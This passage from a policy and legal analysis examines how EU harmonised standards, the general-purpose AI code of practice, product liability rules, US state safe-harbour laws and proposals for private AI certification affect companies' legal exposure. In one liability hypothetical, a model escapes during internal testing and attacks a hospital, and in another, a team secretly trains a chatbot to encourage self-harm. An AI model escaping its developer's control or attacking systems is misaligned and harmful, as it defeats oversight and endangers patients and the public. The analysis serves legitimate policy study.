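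The Commission has so far been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that the delays concerned it but that it was not planning common specifications, though it would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance may help a company understand the Act, but it does not create a presumption. CEN and CENELEC therefore had little reason to fear that the Commission would take over their work.

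### The first cited standard

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard written to support the Act, as CEN-CENELEC announced in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

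EN 18286 governs how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it faithfully and still produce software that makes too many mistakes. The standards that deal more directly with that danger are not ready. The drafts on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026), logging (CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, 2026) only reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, and the cybersecurity draft had a listed publication date of January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, so the total overstates the programme's progress.

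The Commission originally wanted the standards by the end of April 2025. In October 2025, the standards bodies announced an exceptional measure to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If national members support a draft at the enquiry stage, the bodies can publish it without a formal vote. They leave the comments they received for the next version.

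This was not fast enough, because the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 and companies would have had to comply before they knew what the standards required. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendment's recitals list the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons for the postponement.

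The Commission first proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the new dates. The legislature chose fixed dates instead. Under the Commission's version, slow work in a private committee could have postponed the law automatically, and some of the companies represented there would have gained from the delay. Fixed dates remove the incentive to work slowly, although a committee that has seen one deadline move may reasonably expect another to move.

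### Who checks compliance

Ahern (2025) points out in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* that no public authority approves a high-risk system before it goes on sale. The provider carries out a "conformity assessment", signs a declaration that the system meets the Act and attaches the CE mark found on toys and kettles. National market surveillance authorities can investigate once the system is on the market.

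Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the ambulance software, with or without a harmonised standard. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception. Their providers may do the assessment themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering the requirements. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. For biometrics, a private standard can therefore remove the need for an outside audit as well as shift the burden of proof. AI in regulated products goes through the checks that already apply to those products, which for many medical devices include assessment by a notified body.

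Self-assessment weakens the presumption somewhat. The presumption covers a system only if it conforms to the standard, and a provider's own declaration of conformity is not conclusive. An inspector could show that the ambulance company misapplied EN 18286, and the presumption would then no longer apply.

Notified bodies can also benefit from private standards. Under *Article 32*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, an assessment body that meets the relevant cited standards is presumed to satisfy the Act's requirements for assessors.

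Companies can also test a system in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which a national authority supervises the work for a limited time. Ahern notes that a company leaving a sandbox gets no presumption of conformity and suggests that this may discourage companies from taking part. Article 57 gives participants a safe harbour from administrative fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for any damage they cause. It's a little odd that complying with a privately written standard earns a presumption when months of direct supervision by a regulator do not, though a standard at least applies equally to every company that meets it.

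### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Frontier developers mostly fall under a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Article 53 requires providers of these models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

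Article 40 allows a presumption for these models as well, but the harmonised standards now in development cover only high-risk systems. No cited standard can therefore give a frontier developer a presumption of conformity with any of the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the July 2026 amendments did not postpone them.

Article 56 provides for codes of practice in the meantime. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of one, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than a thousand participants contributed, including model providers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. The Commission published the code in July 2025, and a few weeks later the Commission and the member states' representatives endorsed it as adequate. The code is not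 quite a private standard because, although the experts were independent, the AI Office chose them and organised their work.

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI were among the companies that had signed all of it by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

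Articles 53 and 55 allow a provider to rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. The provider still bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can decide that it has failed to demonstrate compliance. With a cited standard, the Commission would presume that the provider had complied and would need to disprove it. The *General FAQ* calls this presumption "unique to harmonised standards", though Article 41 extends it to common specifications.

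| | Harmonised standard | Common specification | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | Private standards bodies | The Commission | Independent experts organised by the AI Office |
| Company that follows it | Gets a presumption, once the Commission cites the standard | Gets a presumption | May use it to demonstrate compliance |
| Company that does not | May show compliance in another way | Must justify an equivalent solution | Must show other adequate means of compliance |

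Signing the code still has practical value. The Commission has indicated that it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, so they do not have to design their own way to prove compliance. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

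The code also brings developers' safety frameworks into EU law. A signatory whose model has systemic risk must write a framework and follow it. Under Commitment 8, for example, it must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance, and describe these assignments in the framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment much as a lawyer would interpret a statute, from its wording, context and purpose, and turns the result into a checklist.

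The safety chapter's wording needs so much interpretation that it would have difficulty meeting the Commission's test for harmonised standards, which leaves no room for arbitrary choices. Before the chapter could support a presumption of conformity, somebody would have to write reproducible tests and pass marks for capabilities such as helping with a cyberattack. The code mostly lets each developer choose its own tests and pass marks, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

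### The dispute over private drafting

Two judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as a purely private matter.

*James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone from Irish Asphalt beneath its floors. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs, then sued the supplier. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice had power to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court held that it did, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference is published in the Official Journal. A private body had written the standard, but the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published the reference.

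In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profit groups asked the Commission for copies of four standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court annulled the refusal. It held that people must be able to read standards that form part of the law, and that this created an overriding public interest in disclosure. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such standards.

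Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, used both judgments in a complaint to the Ombudsman about the AI standards. It argued that if the standards are law, the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working papers, and ensure a better balance of interests. It also claimed that a few large companies dominated the work.

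The Commission replied that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited, and that the 2024 judgment therefore does not cover drafts or minutes. On this reasoning, the public gained a strong claim to read EN 18286 in October 2026, when it was too late to influence the text. The Commission added that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which distribute and sell standards through their national members.

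The Commission also defended private drafting on its merits. It considers it reasonable for companies to take an active part because they have the technical expertise that AI standards need and are the main users of those standards. It pointed out that all four organisations the EU funds to represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions follow the committee's work. The small-business body leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer body, ANEC, says it contributed to that standard from the start. Outsiders can comment at the enquiry stage, and the Commission reviews a standard before it has any legal effect.

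Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. Under the accelerated procedure, a standard can be published unchanged even if a critic submits a sound objection at the enquiry stage. The Commission also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. But it admitted that it had no official figures, and the membership list omits professional affiliations. An "independent" expert could be a consultant who has a large technology company as a client, and the complaint wanted consultants to disclose such clients. The committee's code of conduct also restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

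The subject matter makes this secrecy harder to defend. Ahern observes that the AI Act gives fundamental rights the same weight as product safety, which considerably complicates risk management. Engineers can settle most questions about a lift's brakes, but how often recruitment software may wrongly reject disabled applicants is partly a political question, which a committee of experts has no special authority to answer. The Commission's review could catch a poor answer, but officials who see only the final compromise may not know whom it favours.

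In November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness, as her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing the drafters' affiliations and clients would be a small burden and would leave the drafting with the people who understand the technology.

### What the presumption does in a compensation claim

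*James Elliott*, which held that the harmonised standard was part of EU law, also limited the presumption's effect in private lawsuits. EU law presumed that construction products made to the standard were fit for use. Irish sales law required goods to be of merchantable quality and fit for their purpose. The Court of Justice held that the presumption did not apply when an Irish court decided whether the stone met those Irish requirements.

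The most important compensation rules for AI are in the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. A hospital that lost money in a cyberattack would therefore have to rely on contract or national negligence law. The Commission also proposed a directive to help claimants in fault-based AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

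A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. If the ambulance software gives a heart attack a low priority and the caller suffers brain damage, the company can tell the court that it followed a cited standard. This may help, because the court must consider relevant product safety requirements when it decides whether the software was defective. But the directive contains no presumption that a compliant product is safe, and the court could decide that callers were entitled to expect safer software.

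Breaking the law has a much stronger effect, because Article 10 of the directive requires the court to presume a defect if the claimant proves that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, or if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has presented a plausible case. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would find it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, may only need to show that this is likely. The company can rebut all of these presumptions.

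A voluntary standard is not a mandatory requirement, so departing from one does not trigger the presumption of defect. The injured caller would have to show that the software broke the AI Act itself. The company might then invoke Article 40, because the court would be deciding whether the system conformed to the Act, which Article 40 presumes when a system meets a cited standard. *James Elliott* does not settle this, because it concerned a general law on the sale of goods. If the argument succeeded, the caller would first have to disprove conformity with the Act, or prove the defect another way.

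The directive also has a defence for manufacturers whose product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. This would probably not protect a company that had followed a harmonised standard, because the company was free to choose another method. Another defence, which member states may restrict, applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, so a developer could not succeed merely by showing that the standard left out the test that would have revealed the defect.

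The delay to the high-risk rules affects injured people as well as companies. The AI Act's accuracy requirement will not be mandatory for the ambulance software until December 2027, so until then a claimant cannot use a breach of it to have a defect presumed. Systems already on the market by that date come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, though special rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. If the company launches its software in March 2027 and does not significantly change the design, a caller injured in 2029 will have to prove the defect without relying on a breach of those requirements.

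## US state laws that reward following a named framework

The EU's presumption of conformity leaves most compensation claims to the courts. Some US states have gone further and made compliance with a named framework a defence. Ohio did so in 2018 for companies that lose personal data to hackers, and Colorado and Texas later passed AI laws with their own defences.

### Ohio's defence for data breaches

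Ohio's Data Protection Act helps a business whose customers sue it after hackers steal their personal information. The Act was meant to give organisations a legal incentive to write cybersecurity programmes, according to *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a client alert from the law firm Vorys. It came into force on 2 November 2018, according to *Promoting Better Cybersecurity*, an analysis from Cleveland State University.

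The protection is an affirmative defence, so the business must prove it qualifies. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, it needs a written programme of technical, physical and administrative safeguards that suits its size, resources and the sensitivity of its data. The programme must "reasonably conform" to a framework on the act's list, and the business must have complied with the programme.

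The named frameworks include several documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, the ISO/IEC 27000 series of international standards, and the controls of the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit group. Hospitals and banks can rely on the federal security rules that already bind them. A shop that follows the payment card industry's standard must also conform to another listed framework to qualify.

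Suppose hackers steal the names and card details of 100,000 customers from a retailer, and the customers sue for negligence and breach of contract. If the retailer proves its defence, the negligence claim fails but the contract claim goes ahead, because the act covers only tort claims (claims for civil wrongs such as negligence) alleging that a lack of reasonable security caused the breach. A claim that the retailer took too long to warn its customers would probably survive too. An AI developer could use the defence if hackers stole its users' personal details, but not if its model helped hackers shut down a hospital.

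How far the act protects a careless company depends on what it means to "create, maintain, and comply with" a programme. Say the retailer's programme required staff to install security updates within 30 days, and they missed the one that would have kept the hackers out. The customers would argue that the retailer did not comply. The retailer would reply that no large company follows its own rules perfectly and that the act requires only reasonable conformity. But the act uses "reasonably" to describe how closely the programme must match the framework, not how closely the company must follow the programme. If courts side with the customers, the defence will fail in many of the cases where a company most needs it.

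No reported decision appears to have settled this point or even depended on the defence. One likely reason is that companies often settle data-breach claims before trial. The act may have improved security anyway, but after eight years, companies' lawyers still have to guess how a judge would apply it.

Utah and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2021. Utah avoids Ohio's problem by requiring a business only to comply "reasonably" with its programme, but it denies the defence to a business that knew of the threat and did not act within a reasonable time. Connecticut protects a business only from punitive damages, the extra sum a court may award to punish bad conduct, so its customers can still recover their losses.

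### What Colorado enacted in 2024

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or insurance. Companies that developed or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects people of different races, ages, sexes and so on.

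In an enforcement action, a company would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if it had complied with the relevant section of the act and with the attorney general's rules. This was circular if read literally, because the section itself required reasonable care. The presumption made sense only if the legislature meant compliance with the section's more specific duties. For developers, these were mostly disclosure duties, such as telling customers how they had tested a system for discrimination.

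A company that used a system also needed a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. A framework could therefore help such a company earn the presumption, but only as one measure of whether its programme was reasonable.

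The act's affirmative defence relied more directly on the frameworks. To qualify, a company had to discover and cure its violation and otherwise comply with NIST's framework or an accepted alternative, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. It had to discover the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) or internal review.

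Suppose a lender's own review found that its software was rejecting too many older applicants. The lender could defeat the attorney general's case by correcting the software and proving that it otherwise followed NIST's framework. If a newspaper had exposed the problem first, following the framework would not have been enough.

Under the text in FindLaw's *Enforcement by attorney general*, only the attorney general could enforce the act, and both protections applied only in those enforcement actions. A lender could not have used the presumption or the defence against a rejected borrower who sued under ordinary anti-discrimination law.

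### What was left of it by December 2026

Colorado's legislature postponed its AI act from February to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI then sued to block it, and on 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. According to LawFuel, this was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. A federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement three days later, and the legislature passed a replacement 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate.

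The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), contains no presumption of reasonable care, provides no defence for following a framework, and does not mention NIST or ISO. The legislature also dropped the duty of reasonable care itself, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes, so there is no longer a duty for a presumption to apply to. Companies must instead tell people when they use automated tools in important decisions, explain unfavourable results and, where commercially reasonable, let a human reconsider them.

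According to Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, a 60-day period for correcting violations has replaced the old defence. The attorney general offers this period only if he thinks the violation can be corrected, and can refuse it to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The provision expires in 2030. Complying with the new act is also not a defence under any other law.

The new act treats some companies as compliant because they follow other rules, but those rules come from governments. For example, it treats an insurer this way if the insurer is subject to Colorado's existing insurance rules on algorithms.

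Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) concludes that the 2024 act will not take effect. However, the replacement repeals that act only from 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that xAI's lawsuit might delay the repeal. Under the replacement's wording, the old presumption and defence were still on the statute book in December 2026. They had no practical use because, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general had said he would not enforce the 2024 act that summer while the replacement was pending.

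### The Texas defence

Texas still has a defence that names a framework. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices. For example, a company may not build an AI system that intentionally encourages suicide or crime, or one intended to discriminate unlawfully.

Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), only the attorney general can sue over a violation, and must first give the company 60 days to cure it. A court can then impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it does not. If the attorney general recommends it, a state agency that licenses the company can add its own sanctions. The act's defences do not apply if people harmed by an AI system sue for negligence.

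The Texas act presumes that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", without requiring it to do anything to earn the presumption. This seems to achieve little, because nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care and most of the bans depend on intent. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State-Level AI Governance* (2025) takes the presumption to mean that the attorney general must first prove a violation, but that would be true without it.

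The framework defence is drafted worse. A company escapes liability if it discovers a violation through feedback, testing, guidelines from state agencies or "an internal review process". The clause on internal review, which names NIST, applies only if the company substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, a companion to its main framework, or with another recognised framework. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the clause, including its stray ending. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* and Morgan Lewis instead present compliance with NIST's framework as enough by itself.

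Suppose one team at a chatbot company secretly trains the product to encourage self-harm, and the company, which follows NIST's profile, learns of this only when the attorney general writes to it. Under Davis Polk's reading, the company would be protected from liability. The statute's structure supports the attorney general's case, because it mentions NIST in a list of ways to discover a violation, and the company discovered nothing through internal review. The company might still argue that the attorney general's letter was feedback from an "other person who believes a violation has occurred", but if a court accepted this, the attorney general could enforce very little of the act.

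Unlike the Texas clause, Colorado's defence required a company to cure any violation it found. In Texas, however, a company that cures the violation within the 60-day notice period avoids a lawsuit.

The phrase "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework" may be the most useful part of the Texas act for private AI safety standards, because a standard from an industry body could qualify without new legislation. The act does not specify who decides whether a framework is recognised, so a judge would have to. It also omits Colorado's condition that an alternative framework be at least as strict as the law. It would be harder for a single developer's safety framework to qualify, since the developer would have to show that others recognise it.

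### When the document has no pass mark

To use any of these defences, a company has to show that it followed the document. This is fairly easy if the document gives definite instructions. For example, NIST Special Publication 800-171, which is on Ohio's list, requires organisations to use multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code sent to a phone. An expert witness can check whether a company did so.

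NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in January 2023, mostly describes a process. It lists outcomes for an organisation to work towards, grouped under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

Under Measure 2.11 of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, an organisation should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. Suppose a company sells recruitment software that shortlists 30% of white applicants and 18% of equally qualified Black applicants. To prove it followed Measure 2.11, the company could produce its test plan, a description of the data, the results for each group and the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed them. An engineer could testify that the tests took place before the launch.

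This evidence would show that the company evaluated and documented bias, but also that it knew its software favoured white applicants and sold it anyway. Measure 2.11 does not set a gap at which the company must stop. The 1978 federal guidelines on employee selection, by contrast, generally treated a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In this example the ratio is 60%.

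The attorney general could point out that the framework also covers setting a risk tolerance and acting on test results, so a company that only measured bias did not follow all of it. That argument works well against a company that ignored its own limits, but less well against one that decided in advance to tolerate a 60% ratio, recorded the decision and kept to it.

A court could require the company to have chosen a sensible risk tolerance, but it would then be deciding whether the company took reasonable care, which is the argument the defence was supposed to avoid. If the court accepts whatever tolerance the company chose, the defence is predictable, but qualifying for it does little to show that the software was safe to sell. The same problem would arise if a frontier developer followed every step of a process for testing cyber capabilities but set its own threshold too high.

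ISO/IEC 42001 has firmer requirements for how a company organises itself. The company must have an AI policy, assess risks and carry out internal audits, and it can hire an outside body to certify that it meets these requirements. The standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate or level of bias, so a company could not use a certificate to answer the attorney general's complaint about the recruitment software.

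There is still a reasonable case for rewarding process. AI systems do such different jobs that no single pass mark could suit them all, and a company that tests its product and records the results is more likely to notice a problem. The records also help investigators. After a consumer complaint, the Texas attorney general can demand performance metrics and descriptions of the system's known limitations and safeguards, and a company that followed NIST's framework would have these ready. These seem better arguments for requiring the process, or for reducing a fine, than for excusing a company from liability altogether.

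### Fixed and changing versions

A legislature that names a framework has to decide whether it means one edition or whichever edition is current. Ohio, Texas and Colorado (in its 2024 act) all chose the current edition of the NIST frameworks they named.

An Ohio business that follows NIST's cybersecurity framework has one year to conform after NIST publishes a revision. Texas allows no such period for the Generative AI Profile, so a company that substantially complies could find its programme out of date as soon as a new edition is published. A court might be lenient, but the act refers to the "most recent version" without specifying whether that means the most recent at the time of the violation, the internal review or the trial.

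Naming a fixed edition avoids these problems, and legislators know exactly what they have approved. But the edition becomes outdated, and the legislature might take years to update the reference. In the meantime, a company could keep its legal protection by following tests the field had abandoned. This would matter more for AI than for most technologies.

If a state law refers to the latest version of a framework, the body that writes the framework can change the law's effect without any vote in the state. Constitutional limits on delegation may restrict how far a legislature can allow this. Arthur Andersen made a similar complaint about the SEC's advance approval of FASB's standards.

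In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI framework. Colorado had tied a law against algorithmic discrimination to the latest version of that framework, so federal officials who disliked the law could have weakened one of the standards it relied on by editing the framework.

Ohio gives businesses a year to comply with a revised framework, which eases the move to a stricter edition but doesn't address the risk of a laxer one. No Ohio official can reject a bad revision as the SEC can reject an accounting standard, so the legislature would have to amend the act. Colorado's 2024 act let the attorney general designate additional frameworks but not remove NIST's. The European Union handles this better, because a revised standard creates no presumption until the Commission cites it.

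### Who writes the framework and who checks

NIST is part of the US Department of Commerce, so its AI framework is not a private standard. ISO and the IEC, which jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, are international bodies outside any government. The card industry wrote the payment card standard on Ohio's list of cybersecurity frameworks. Ohio has therefore given private cybersecurity standards the kind of legal effect that a frontier developer might want for a private AI standard, though its law relies on more specific documents and covers a narrower set of claims.

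None of these state laws requires a company to obtain an outside audit before it claims protection. Some of the frameworks on Ohio's list have their own assessors, but a business can choose one that has none. The first outsider to examine an Ohio retailer's security programme may therefore be an expert its customers hire after a breach.

Late checking costs nothing unless something goes wrong, and the customers' expert has no reason to favour the retailer. But a company cannot know whether it was protected until a court rules, which removes much of the predictability that makes a defence valuable. If no one sues, a programme that exists only on paper can also go unnoticed for years. An Ohio bill of 2025 would use licensed private verifiers to fill this gap for AI.

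## Proposals to exchange private certification for protection from lawsuits

Ohio's House Bill 628 would give AI companies some protection from lawsuits over injuries their systems cause if they let a licensed private body check those systems. The idea grew out of two earlier proposals. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, want governments to make private oversight compulsory. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, would keep it voluntary and attract companies with protection from lawsuits.

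### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it or keep them current. Companies and their standards bodies know more, but voters cannot hold them to account, and many of the decisions are political, such as how much danger to accept for faster progress.

Their scheme, first published in 2019, divides the work between government and private regulators. The government sets the outcome it wants, either as a number (such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or as a principle (such as public confidence in road safety). Private regulators, which may be businesses or non-profits, devise ways to achieve it and apply for licences. The government licenses several of them and audits their results. AI companies must buy the services of one licensed regulator, but they can choose which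 one and switch.

The private regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, not leniency, because they must all achieve the same outcome to keep their licences. This works only if the government can measure that outcome. It can count car accidents, but it would have more trouble measuring the outcome in Hadfield and Clark's example for frontier AI, which concerns biological weapons.

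In that example, the government sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. A group of experts grants licences based on whether a company's testing justifies "high confidence" that even the best available attacks on a model would not help terrorists make certain toxins. The experts decide what counts as high confidence and revise their view as they learn more.

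Nobody can count the attacks that a good test prevented, so the experts would mostly have to judge the testing methods. This requires the technical knowledge that governments supposedly lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would need more experts, but they expect the job to be easier because officials would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. This advantage nearly disappears for frontier AI, where Ball and Ramakrishnan counted only five to ten American developers.

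A small industry also makes competition between private regulators harder. Each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them, and Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not easily support such a market. They answer in part that regulators could work in many countries at once, with each government licensing those that meet its own goals. That would bring more clients to regulators of facial recognition or banking software, but it would add few frontier developers.

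### Ball's proposal

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledges Hadfield and Clark as a major influence. He wrote it while he was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that has since turned the idea into model legislation. His scheme has seven parts:

1. A legislature authorises a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry.
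2. Each private body publishes safety and security standards. A developer can opt in to certification by one of these bodies, which then audits it once a year.
3. The certified developer gets a safe harbour from all tort liability for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission periodically audits each private body and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. The safe harbour does not apply if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
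6. The private body can end a developer's protection if the developer does not comply.
7. The commission can revoke a private body's licence for negligence, for example if the body ignored a developer's failure to comply.

The safe harbour is close to immunity. In the earlier example, a hospital lost $40 million when an attacker used an AI model to shut it down. If the model's developer had a certificate and was merely careless, the hospital would recover nothing from the developer. It could still sue the attacker, if he could be found. The developer would remain liable if its own model escaped during internal testing and attacked the hospital, because no user would have misused the model. Claims under civil rights and consumer protection statutes would also survive.

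Ball's earlier essay, *putting private governance into action*, proposed protection from all tort liability in the state. The later paper proposes a narrower safe harbour and suggests ways to limit it further. For example, the safe harbour could stop at a threshold such as $500 million of property damage, above which there would be only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection.

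Ball's main argument for protecting developers from misuse claims is that AI resembles electricity or the telephone network. Fraud victims cannot sue the phone company just because the fraudster used a telephone. He adds that liability usually depends on whether a harm was foreseeable, and that almost any harm is foreseeable from a machine that can do general intellectual work. However, AI developers can often recognise and refuse a dangerous request, which weakens the comparison with telephones. Ball himself lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility for.

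Ball also criticises lawsuits as a way to compensate people. He reports that victims receive roughly half the money from tort cases, with lawyers and administration taking most of the rest. The federal vaccine injury programme delivers an estimated 85% to victims, but it pays people who give up the right to sue in the ordinary way. Ball's scheme would take away the hospital's claim without creating a fund to replace it.

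Developers might choose the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball proposes that when the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses protection. He imagines a certifier that quietly lets one developer skip an expensive defence against a known attack. Hackers then steal the data of hundreds of millions of users, and the certifier loses its licence. A rival developer that used the same certifier must find a new one, even though it did nothing wrong. Both developers therefore have a reason to avoid certifiers with bad reputations.

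Ball calls this a blunt instrument and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. It becomes harder to use as a certifier grows. If one body certified most of the frontier developers, officials might hesitate to punish it because doing so would expose most of the industry to lawsuits on the same day.

Ball later drafted a federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, with a different emphasis. Its stated purposes include transparency and reinforcing the common law, which judges make case by case, as a way to govern AI.

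### Ohio House Bill 628

Representative Ty Mathews introduced *H. B. No. 628* in the Ohio General Assembly on 11 December 2025, according to the legislature's official summary, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026). The bill covers any AI model or application used in the state, from a frontier model to a small company's scheduling software, but verification is voluntary.

The attorney general would license the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). The office could delegate this job to an advisory council whose members may not work for AI companies or own shares in them, except through funds. The verifiers' application and renewal fees would pay for licensing and oversight.

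An applicant must submit a detailed plan. It has to name the risks it will check and define an acceptable level of mitigation for each one, with measurable targets, data sources and methods. It must also set out:

- the technical and operational requirements that developers will have to meet, and how it will audit them
- how it will monitor systems after it has verified them
- which incidents and newly discovered risks developers must report to it
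- how it will order corrections and withdraw verification
- its staff, its funding and how it will stay independent.

The attorney general may grant a licence if the applicant is independent of the AI industry and every part of the plan is adequate. The licence lists the risks that the verifier may check.

The Ohio bill departs from Hadfield and Clark's proposal on the point they cared about most, which is who decides what outcome is acceptable. They would leave that decision to an accountable government, whereas the bill would have the private applicant propose the definition and the attorney general decide only whether it was adequate. Two verifiers could therefore hold licences for the same risk with different definitions of acceptable.

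A verifier could also change its standards as soon as it notified the attorney general, who would have six months to reject the change. This would keep the standards current, but a developer could rely on a weakened standard for months before any official examined it.

A verified company would get a "rebuttable presumption against liability" in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage if it met three conditions. The system must have been verified by a licensed verifier when the injury happened. The injury must have come from a risk that the verifier was licensed to check and did check. If the licence covered only one part of the market, the system must belong to that part.

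To rebut the presumption, the injured person must prove two things by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard that requires a fact to be highly probable and not just more likely than not. One is that the company did something on the bill's list:

- engaged in intentional, willful or reckless misconduct
- obtained verification through material misrepresentations or omissions
- failed to adhere to what it had told the verifier
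- failed to satisfy a condition of the verification
- failed to disclose newly identified risks, known shortcomings in its safeguards or other required information
- failed to make a correction that the verifier had ordered.

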